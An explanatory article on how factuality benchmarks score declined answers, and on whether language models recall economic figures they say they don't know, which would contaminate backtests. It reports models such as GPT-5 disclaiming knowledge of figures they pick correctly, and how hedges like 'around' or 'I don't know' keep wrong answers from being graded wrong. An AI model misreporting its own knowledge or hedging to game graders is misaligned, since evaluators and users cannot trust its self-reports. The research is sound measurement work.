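| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*) | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | *c* / (*c* + *i*) | 60% | 83% |
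| SimpleQA's F-score | 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*) | 60% | 62.5% |
| AA-Omniscience index | 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *i* + *n*) | 20 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | *i* / (*i* + *n*) | 100% | 20% |

Model A scores higher on accuracy, and model B scores better on every other measure, but the two could have learned the same facts. If B had to answer the 40 questions it declined and got 10 of them right, it would have 60 right and 40 wrong, the same as A.

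Accuracy on attempted questions can mislead, because a model that answers one question correctly and declines the other 99 scores 100%. The F-score is a compromise that takes the harmonic mean of this accuracy and the share of all questions answered correctly.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including declined ones. B's rate is therefore 20%, although only 17% of the answers it gave were wrong. A model that never declines has a rate of 100% even if it gets 99 questions out of 100 right. AA-Omniscience also has a category for partially correct answers, which count in the denominators of its scores, but the example has none.

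### SimpleQA and its F-score

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that should not change over time. About a third of the answers are dates and 15% are numbers.

The question writers tried each question on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one response was wrong. A question that all four models declined would not have qualified. The benchmark therefore over-represents questions that GPT-4 answered incorrectly.

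Its results include a real pair of models similar to A and B. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and declined 1%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined 35%. Of the questions each attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.6%. (The paper lists 38.0% for GPT-4o, but 38.6% follows from its other figures.) GPT-4o still had the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0. On the same counts, AA-Omniscience's index would put Claude well ahead, at −7 to GPT-4o's −23.

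Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score has a loophole, because a model always gains by guessing when it has at least an even chance of being right. The loophole is actually wider than that. In the formula, a declined question adds 1 to the denominator and an attempted one adds 2, whether the answer is right or wrong. A right answer also adds 2 to the numerator. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering instead of declining therefore adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. That raises the expected score whenever

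*p* > F / 2

where F is the model's current score. Model B, with an F-score of 62.5%, should answer any question on which it has more than a 31% chance. A model with an F-score of 10% should answer at anything above 5%. So the F-score does least to discourage guessing in the weakest models, whose guesses are usually the worst. It also depends on the prompt, since Pan and colleagues found that more cautious wording changes how many questions the same model answers.

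### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

GPT-3.5-turbo declined when the Bank of England economists invited it to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by contrast, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pre-training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes the model is calibrated, as base models tend to be after pre-training.

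The rest of the argument is about why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns none. Answering therefore has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right, even a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday.

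"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and finds that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points and a decline scores 0. Answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero:

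*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, which means *p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester sets *L* / (1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, apparently by mistake.) With a penalty of *L*, model A scores 60 − 40*L* and model B scores 50 − 10*L*. They tie when *L* is one third, the penalty for a threshold of 25%. If the two models had learned the same facts, B would have got 25% of its declined questions right, so it was right to decline them only if the threshold is above 25%.

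A tester can create the same incentives by awarding *t* points for a declined answer and zero for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues did this in training, with 0.1 points for a declined answer.

### Two OpenAI models with similar accuracy

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The last two columns below follow from the first three.

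| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when attempted | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model would have matched that accuracy if it had correctly answered just 4% of the questions it declined.

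Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, tested "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. For ordinary accuracy scoring, the added text explains that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess. With this rule stated, the GPT-5 model became more accurate than o4-mini. Its lower score on the standard test therefore seems to have come from reticence rather than from knowing fewer of the answers.

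Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from reducing hallucinations. They had four large models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then checked whether its two answers agreed, and the system declined to answer if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this method.

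The argument covers how a model should behave to maximise its score, but not how much benchmarks have shaped the models people use. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored below its predecessor on SimpleQA accuracy, so a developer can evidently accept a lower score in return for fewer errors.

The researchers acknowledge some limits. Dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is better than dividing them into right and wrong, but they call it a "false trichotomy" because it ignores the size of an error and the degree of doubt. An inflation rate off by 0.1 percentage points is penalized as heavily as one off by 10. Any fixed penalty is also somewhat arbitrary, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Open rubrics make the penalty clear but don't settle what it should be. They also change what the test measures, because hardly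 any user states a penalty when asking for a figure, so a model could follow a stated rule perfectly and still decline too often in an ordinary chat.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them. One question calls for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is similar to asking for an inflation rate.

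The models have no access to search. Their instructions are to give only the answer, and to say clearly if they don't know it, since that is better than getting it wrong. These instructions encourage models to decline, whereas SimpleQA's standard version gives them only the question, so a model's rates of declining on the two tests aren't comparable.

The index deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. In the original results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and had the best index, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a future version could halve the penalty. They also point out that no model came close to declining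 everything, since even the most reticent attempted 42% of the questions.

Scores have since risen a good deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy and renamed the index "Net Score". Most models score lower on the new version, so its results shouldn't be compared with earlier ones. These were the leaders shortly after the launch:

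| Score | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at the next setting down, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Any one of the three scores can be calculated from the other two. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and has a Net Score of 46, so about 22% of its responses were wrong and its hallucination rate was roughly 70%. Carbon got only about 59% right, but fewer than 5% of its responses were wrong. The two differ in much the same way as models A and B, and which one is better depends on how much harm a wrong figure does.

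Argon is not among the top three on Net Score, although its 4% looks even more impressive. So it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly, and it must have declined or only partly answered at least half of them.

The extreme case is a much smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B. In early September 2026, before the change of version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed it as having the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 1%. Judging by its name, it has about one billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models generally get fewer answers right. If it got 5% of the questions right, for example, a hallucination rate of 1% would mean that it answered another 1% wrongly and declined or partly answered the remaining 94%. Any plausible figure for so small a model leads to the same conclusion, that its hallucination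 rate was low because it rarely gave an answer.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

The questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience all have answers, so neither benchmark tests whether a model declines when no good answer exists. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions without a good answer, along with ordinary ones. The questions without a good answer cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the model's information is out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear.

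The main score is recall, the share of questions the model declined out of those it should have declined. A model that declined everything would have perfect recall, so the researchers also measured precision, the share of declines that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so they concentrated on recall.

The benchmark's out-of-date questions most resemble a request for last month's inflation rate. One of its datasets, FreshQA, contains questions about facts that change, and the benchmark treats a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the models' training data ended. Models that were more accurate on the other FreshQA questions tended to be worse at declining these. Model size made almost no difference to recall across the whole benchmark.

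Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. One was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced appropriate declines by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, where it improved accuracy.

With more room to reason, s1.1 became more accurate, but it did not decline unanswerable questions more often, and on one dataset it declined them less often. The models sometimes expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite final answer. They also invented missing details to solve a problem.

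A likely cause is a training reward that gives credit only for right answers, which encourages guessing just as a right-or-wrong benchmark does. The researchers found some support for this in Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Appropriate declines generally increased during the earlier stages of instruction tuning, then fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check.

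But reasoning training does not always make models decline less. In SimpleQA's original results, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined 9% and 28.5% of the questions, compared with about 1% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Among later reasoning models, o4-mini declined 1% and gpt-5-thinking-mini 52%. SimpleQA's questions all have answers, so these results don't directly contradict AbstentionBench, but they suggest that the reward used in training matters more than whether a model reasons. AbstentionBench's main comparison also covers only two pairs of models, both now old.

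A system prompt that described when to decline increased recall in reasoning and ordinary models without much loss of precision, but the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

### Where a hedged figure falls

All these scores depend on which responses the benchmark counts as declines. Searching for stock phrases is unreliable, so benchmarks usually have another language model grade the responses.

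SimpleQA's grader receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and checks whether any claim in the response contradicts the correct answer. Its instructions use the names of Barack Obama's two daughters as an example. A response that admits not knowing the names but states that he has three children is graded "incorrect" because the number is wrong. A similar response that states that he has two children is graded "not attempted". Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two, though they did not study its performance formally.

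AA-Omniscience uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. The grading instructions give more weight to an admission of ignorance than to any guesses that come with it. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, the grade is "not attempted", even if one of them is right.

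Neither set of instructions covers every kind of hedge, but they give a fair idea of how each grader should treat replies about UK CPIH inflation in February 2021, when the rate was 0.7%:

| Response | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| "It was 0.7%, but I'm not certain." | Correct | Probably correct |
| "It was under 1%." | Not attempted | Probably partially correct |
| "It was around 0.4%." | Not attempted | Probably incorrect |
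| "I don't know, but it could have been 0.4%." | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "It was 0.4%." | Incorrect | Incorrect |

On SimpleQA and WikiProfile, adding "around" to a wrong figure keeps it from counting as wrong. On AA-Omniscience, adding "I don't know" has the same effect. A vague answer such as "under 1%" avoids a penalty on both SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. A model that gave every figure this vaguely would have an AA-Omniscience index of 0 and a hallucination rate of 0%.

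Extra precision can also keep an answer from being graded fully correct. Under AA-Omniscience's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28 million.

AbstentionBench defines a decline more broadly, and can count a response that expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer for July 2021 might well count, because it came with a disclaimer. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may come from grading errors.

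Papers that use the same questions or score names may still count answers differently. *Cortex* (2026) reports SimpleQA results from a grader with shorter instructions, which class incomplete answers as incorrect and very vague ones as not attempted. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), a benchmark modelled on SimpleQA, counts partial answers as "not attempted" and calls the F-score "accuracy". By that definition, model B would have an "accuracy" of 62.5% and beat model A, even though model A answered ten more questions correctly.

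## Do models know economic figures that they say they do not know?

Economists backtest a forecasting method by running it on past data. For example, they give it the data available at the end of May 2023, ask for June's inflation rate, and compare the forecast with the actual rate. An accurate forecast is evidence of skill only if the method has no access to June's rate. A language model trained on text from 2024 may have stored that rate, so a perfect forecast could be recall. A similar worry led the Bank of England economists to ask GPT-3.5-turbo about inflation.

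Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that researchers can't tell from a model's forecasts alone whether it remembered the outcomes. Researchers want the forecast that the model would have made if its training had stopped in May 2023, but the model they test was also trained on later text. If its forecast is right, the model may have forecast well or remembered the outcome. If the forecast is wrong, the model may have made a genuine forecasting error, or it may have stored the outcome and be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know it. Any forecast it makes is therefore compatible with any forecast it would have made without the later training. The argument assumes nothing about how models behave, so evidence about what a model has stored could still help.

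The easiest way to find out which outcomes a model has learned is to ask it. If its answers were reliable, researchers could drop those outcomes and test it on the rest. Qian and colleagues built a benchmark, FinDendro, to find out whether this works. They also tested two other common safeguards, which are trusting the developer's stated knowledge cutoff and telling the model to answer as if it were an earlier date.

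### How FinDendro separates answers from claims

FinDendro contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly values of twelve economic series, including inflation, unemployment, mortgage rates and the oil price. Another 540 are month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 are monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is the figure published at the time, not a later revision.

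Each fact has four questions. For US inflation in June 2023, the possible answers are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.

| Question | What the model has to do | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Pick the inflation rate for June 2023 | The four rates |
| Recall | Recall the rate from memory | Each rate twice, once as known and once as a guess |
| Prediction | "Predict" the rate for June 2023 | Each rate twice, once as already known and once as a prediction |
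| Dated prediction | Predict the rate as if today were 31 May 2023 | The same eight options |

The recall question requires a model to choose a rate even if it says it doesn't know the rate. The question therefore collects both an answer and the model's claim about that answer, and neither depends on the model's willingness to respond.

A model can easily get some economic figures right without knowing them. Unemployment often barely changes from one month to the next, so a model that remembers May's level can guess June's. The answer options are about one typical monthly change apart, so if the figure moved by less than half that distance, the option closest to last month's value is correct. Qian and colleagues excluded these cases, which made up 47% of the numerical facts, when measuring accuracy. They kept the June 2023 example because inflation fell from 4.0% in May to 3.0% in June, and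 a model relying on May's rate would have picked 3.4%.

The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of the months, so a model that always answered "unchanged" would have a misleadingly high accuracy of 78%. The researchers therefore calculated accuracy separately for increases, cuts and unchanged rates, and averaged the three. Under this method, the same model would score 100% on unchanged rates and 0% on both increases and cuts, for an average of one third.

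These controls leave 1,007 numerical facts with four options each and 333 policy facts with three, so the score for random guessing is

(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

### What the models knew and what they claimed

Qian and colleagues tested four large models and two small Qwen models. The third column below covers all 2,226 facts. The fourth covers only the 1,340 controlled facts and is calculated from the counts the researchers published for the four large models.

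| Model | Right on the value question | Claimed to know, all facts | Claimed to know, controlled facts | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 52% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | – | 40% | 30% |
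| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | – | 38% | 31% |

In the headline comparison, GPT-5 got 76% of facts right but claimed to know only 38%. Those percentages come from different sets of facts. On the controlled facts alone, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%, so the gap is about 31 percentage points instead of 38, which is still large.

The 61% also needs unpacking, because it combines facts from before and after GPT-5's knowledge ran out. Before that point, GPT-5 said it didn't know 46% of the controlled facts, and it got 75% of those right. After it, GPT-5 said it didn't know any of them, and got 33% right. That 33% is a better guide than 27% to how well GPT-5 guesses, since it can extrapolate a trend. If it guessed equally well about earlier months, it must have had some real knowledge of about 63% of the earlier facts it disclaimed:

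0.63 + 0.37 × 0.33 ≈ 0.75

The same calculation gives roughly 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and well under 10% for GPT-4o and Llama. "I do not know" was therefore mostly accurate for GPT-4o and Llama, and least accurate for the strongest model.

Share prices show most clearly that models can know figures they say they don't know. GPT-5 picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. When asked for Intel's closing price at the end of January 2021, it said it didn't know, then guessed $55.51, which was correct to the cent. For the Federal Reserve's decisions, how often each of the four large models claimed to know the answer was much closer to how often it was right.

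GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it said it knew a value, so it may have said so only when it was nearly certain, rather than misjudging what it knew. The students Koriat and Goldsmith tested were similarly cautious when wrong answers were heavily penalized. A person who was fairly sure of an old share price might also say they didn't know it. Either way, if researchers limited a backtest to outcomes GPT-5 said it didn't know, it could still identify most of them.

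Llama, by contrast, overstated its knowledge. It claimed to know 53% of the values in the economic series but got only 32% right. The two Qwen models overstated theirs more, claiming to know about 70% of all facts although their accuracy was not far above chance.

### Where knowledge ends and where claims end

FinDendro's facts are dated, so the researchers could estimate when each model's knowledge ran out. They took the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and set a threshold halfway between that and chance:

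threshold = chance + ½ × (accuracy in 2015–2020 − chance)

The measured cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above this threshold. They used a similar rule to find when each model stopped claiming knowledge, and also asked it directly for its cutoff.

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Model's own answer | Developer's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
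| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None published |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 was fairly accurate about when its knowledge ended, but poor at judging whether it knew individual facts from before then. Llama kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance. It may have learned in training that it should know about 2022, but stored few figures from that year, though FinDendro can't confirm this explanation.

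In a backtest, a stated cutoff that is too early is a worse error than one that is too late, which only makes researchers discard months they might have used. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave its cutoff as July 2024, but its measured knowledge extended through the third quarter, so a test starting in August could include outcomes it had memorized.

The estimates depend on the threshold. When Qian and colleagues lowered it from one half to one third of the way up from chance, the results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek moved by at most one quarter. But the gap between what GPT-4o knows and what it claims to know grew from one quarter to six quarters, so its row in the table is less reliable.

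### What happens when the model has to pretend

Researchers who want a realistic backtest often tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. In FinDendro, GPT-5 said it already knew the outcome for 39% of the facts when asked the ordinary prediction question, but for only 1% when the prompt gave today's date as the last day of the previous month. Its accuracy hardly changed, falling from 76% to 75%.

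Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero and GPT-4o's from 33% to 4%, again with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek's claims rose from 37% to 46%. None of the four became noticeably worse at picking the real outcome, although a forecaster without access to it should have.

In a backtest within its measured knowledge window, GPT-5 would have labeled 99% of its answers as predictions and gotten 82% of those right. It scored 39% on facts from after its knowledge ended.

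### Saying "I don't know" and declining are different

FinDendro measures claims that accompany an answer, not refusals to answer, and a model that says it doesn't know a figure may still supply it when asked. GPT-4o apparently disclaimed knowledge of share prices when "I do not know" was a listed option, but supplied them freely when it wasn't. In FinDendro, which listed that option, it claimed to know essentially none of the prices. In an earlier study, Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked it for similar figures in an open format, where it had to write the month-end price itself. It declined only 7 of 5,451 questions about the largest group of companies between 2014 and September 2023. Its answers were off by 3% on average, so many of them can't have been exact.

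The wording of the claim matters too. FinDendro's recall question included an instruction to say so if the model didn't know the value. On the prediction question, which had no such instruction, GPT-4o's claims rose from 20% to 33% and Llama's from 48% to 63%.

Picking a figure from a list is also easier than producing it. GPT-5's high accuracy on facts it said it did not know therefore shows that it had useful information about the outcomes, but not that it could have written each figure itself. To test that, researchers need to ask it for the number.

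### Free recall of economic data

Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023. They asked for a figure and a confidence score, with no options. These were its average errors, in percentage points:

| Figure | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
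| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The earlier period covers 1990 to September 2023. An average error of 0.03 points over 405 months of unemployment data is hard to explain without extensive memorisation. The later period has only 17 months, or six quarters for GDP, but its errors are many times larger.

The researchers recorded declines in a separate column instead of counting them as errors. They counted "null" or 0 as a decline, and in some tests they also included missing data. For the four rates in the table, the column has one case in 1,350 before the cutoff and none in 57 after it. GPT-4o gave a number for every month it could not have known, so a lack of declines does not show that a model knows the figures.

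For small companies, by contrast, GPT-4o declined to give more than a third of the prices from before its cutoff, but far fewer when the prompt included the previous two months' prices.

| Declines for the smallest fifth of companies | No earlier prices in the prompt | Previous two prices in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| January 1990 to September 2023 | 6,828 of 18,753 (36%) | 565 of 18,752 (3%) |
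| October 2023 to December 2024 | 479 of 717 (67%) | 184 of 717 (26%) |

A model given two recent prices can estimate the next one, so the fall in declines after GPT-4o was given extra prices does not show that it could already recall the figures. Declines also fell sharply for months after the cutoff, when it had no figures to recall. For the largest companies from 2014 onwards, the extra prices instead raised declines from 7 to 234. Lopez-Lira and colleagues plausibly attribute the high number of declines for small companies to uncertainty about less prominent stocks. Forcing an answer to the 6,828 declined questions would have shown how many of those prices the model could produce.

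Excluding questions that a model declined to answer also affects its measured error. GPT-4o gave 64% of the prices requested for the smallest companies, and its average error of 25% covers only those.

Some of the errors may come from stock splits rather than poor recall. GPT-4o was off by 0.4% on Meta's share price and by 36% on Apple's, and its answers for Apple were mostly too low. Apple has split its stock several times, while Meta never has. Many websites adjust old prices for later splits, so GPT-4o may have been giving correct split-adjusted prices for Apple. Qian and colleagues reversed these adjustments in their data and required a price "as quoted at the time", which at least makes the intended figure clear.

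### When the researchers rule out declines

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly US data going back to the 1940s. With their first prompts, the model often failed to answer or gave a range, so they told it always to answer and never to give a range. They don't report how many questions it had declined, so their results cover only forced answers.

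They asked every question ten times and averaged the answers. For the 2010s, the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. In the last two series, the model followed the business cycle but missed many of the quarterly swings. Because it had to answer, it also supplied figures up to 2027, well past its cutoff of April 2024. A reader could not tell from the numbers alone which were recalled and which were forecast.

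Recall also got worse before the cutoff, with errors roughly doubling over the last year of the training data for most of the series. Crane and colleagues suggest that fewer documents about recent months existed when the developer collected the text, because books and academic papers take time to appear.

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP and then revise it, sometimes by a lot. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure, the model's answers behaved like a weighted average of about 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the weights were about 34% and 66%. The model had apparently learned from text reporting first estimates and text reporting revised figures without fully separating the two. Such an answer is wrong by either official figure, but it contains a good deal of information about both.

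*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* describes a similar loss of detail in newer models. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about 1,300 past events from a prediction market. One model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but got the date of the ceremony wrong by a week. The prompt told the models to say when they didn't remember an event, and the main analysis separated those responses from wrong answers.

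Models made worse forecasts on new questions when they had misremembered the outcomes of similar past events. Having no memory of those events was also associated with worse forecasts, but about a third as strongly. Scoring "I don't remember" as a wrong answer would have hidden this difference. The study is observational, so thin training data on a subject could have caused both the poor recall and the poor forecasts.

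### Instructions to forget

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for quarterly GDP growth while telling it not to use information from after 2010. They placed this instruction in the system prompt, in the user's message or in both. For quarters from 2011 to 2023, the results were:

| Where the instruction appeared | Declined | Average error when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 1 of 51 | 0.05 points |
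| User's message only | 32 of 50 | 0.61 points |
| Both | 38 of 51 | 0.59 points |

The first row shows that GPT-4o could produce nearly all these growth rates almost exactly. In the other two rows, it declined to answer most of the same questions. This is the clearest evidence in these studies of a model withholding economic figures it could recall, although the researchers had told it to do so. A tester who saw only the last row might easily conclude that GPT-4o had stored little about GDP after 2010.

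The result also shows why the answer format matters. FinDendro's date instruction changed what models claimed but not how accurate they were, and its format gave them no way to decline. GPT-4o could decline here, and often did. The answers it still gave were less accurate, but it may have still been using later data while imitating a forecaster from 2010.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) designed a way to detect this kind of leak without an answer key. In one prompt, they told the model that it was May 2005, gave it the latest US interest rate, GDP growth and inflation, and told it not to use any other knowledge from after May 2002. They then asked for the Federal Reserve's rate in May 2006. Kimi K2 reasoned at length from the Fed's behaviour in the 1990s and forecast 5.0%, which was the actual rate on that date.

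One correct forecast proves nothing, so the test checks whether the forecasts change with the date. It repeats the question many times, then moves the supposed date far into the future while keeping the statistics and the ban the same. A model that obeyed the ban should give the same spread of forecasts for both dates. If the spreads differ, the model must have been using information it associates with the real date.

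Their second test moves the date of the ban forward to match the original forecast date. It checks for a subtler bias, which arises because a model has extensive background knowledge about the years in its training data that it will lack when it forecasts the real future. A difference on this test is harder to interpret if the model has already failed the first.

None of the models Eliseev and Seleznev tested passed either test. Bias might not explain every failure, since a forecaster who knew nothing after 2002 might still expect the economy to work differently in a distant year. But the prompt gave the models no information about that year except the date. Eliseev and Seleznev also warn that passing would not prove that a model was free of bias.

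### Why a failed recall test can't clear a backtest

A model that declines or answers wrongly when asked for last year's inflation rates may still have stored them, so these responses don't show that a backtest is safe to run. The backtest uses a different prompt, usually full of news and earlier data, which may be closer to the text the model learned from. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat any recall test as a lower bound on what a model has stored. Exact matches across many months show that the model has stored the data, but a failure is inconclusive because a different prompt might still elicit it.

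This objection also applies to FinDendro. Qian and colleagues advise researchers to measure where a model's knowledge ends and choose test periods after that point, with a margin for error. For Llama, the measured cutoff would let researchers test on ten quarters before the developer's stated date. But the evidence that Llama has no knowledge of those quarters is that it failed multiple-choice questions about them. It may still have stored something that would help it forecast, such as which industries did well. The stated cutoff is the safer choice when it is later than the measured one.

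Many researchers don't check what a model already knows. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of trading systems built on language models. The model's prior knowledge was relevant to 16 of them, and 11 of those reported nothing about it. The reviewers chose the studies by hand, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field.

One alternative is to hide names and dates so that the model can't connect a question to a stored outcome, but this works poorly on long documents. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the identifying details from company earnings calls, GPT-4o still named the company in 66% of calls by large firms and 31% by small ones. It named even the largest firms less than 8% of the time from a single anonymised headline, but such a headline may also contain too little information to be useful for forecasting.

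Another approach is to use a model trained only on text from before the test period. This removes the problem if the dates on the training text are reliable. The models of this kind in FinDendro had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and were too small to be much use. They scored between 25% and 30% on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so they did not do much better on facts that could have been in their training text.

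The most dependable test is to ask about figures that nobody has published yet, and the results can be quite different from those of a backtest. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts matched standard benchmarks when prompts simulated past dates, but were mostly inaccurate and out of date when they collected the forecasts in real time.

Models sometimes do well in live tests. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate sixteen US indicators every hour in the weeks before each official release. Over six months, the best model, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists on the study's main score, which gives more weight to indicators that move the stock market. But six months of monthly releases gives only about six results per indicator, too few to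 reliably separate skill from luck. Such tests also have to exclude estimates made after the release. When the models continued for five days after a release, their estimates jumped to the published figure.

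## What does a decline show about the training data?

Economists who run backtests need to know what a model learned from. Authors also want to know whether a developer used their books, and benchmark makers want to know whether their questions were in the training data. The easiest check is to ask the model for the text, but a decline is very weak evidence that the model never saw it.

### Exposure, memorisation and reproduction

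People who argue about training data often run three claims together:

- Exposure: the document was in the training data.
- Memorisation: the model stored the text closely enough for someone to reconstruct it from the model.
- Reproduction: the model outputs the text when a user asks for it.

Memorisation in this sense requires more than learning a fact, since a model can learn an inflation rate without storing the sentence or table it came from.

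Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for an official table of UK food price inflation, with one rate for each of twelve months, and it replies, "I can't reproduce that table." There are at least three possible explanations for this reply.

| Was the table in the training data? | Did the model memorise it? | Why might the model decline? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | It has nothing to reproduce |
| Yes | No | The table appeared too rarely to leave a usable trace |
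| Yes | Yes | Its training or instructions discourage copying published text |

The reply fits every row, so it refutes neither exposure nor memorisation.

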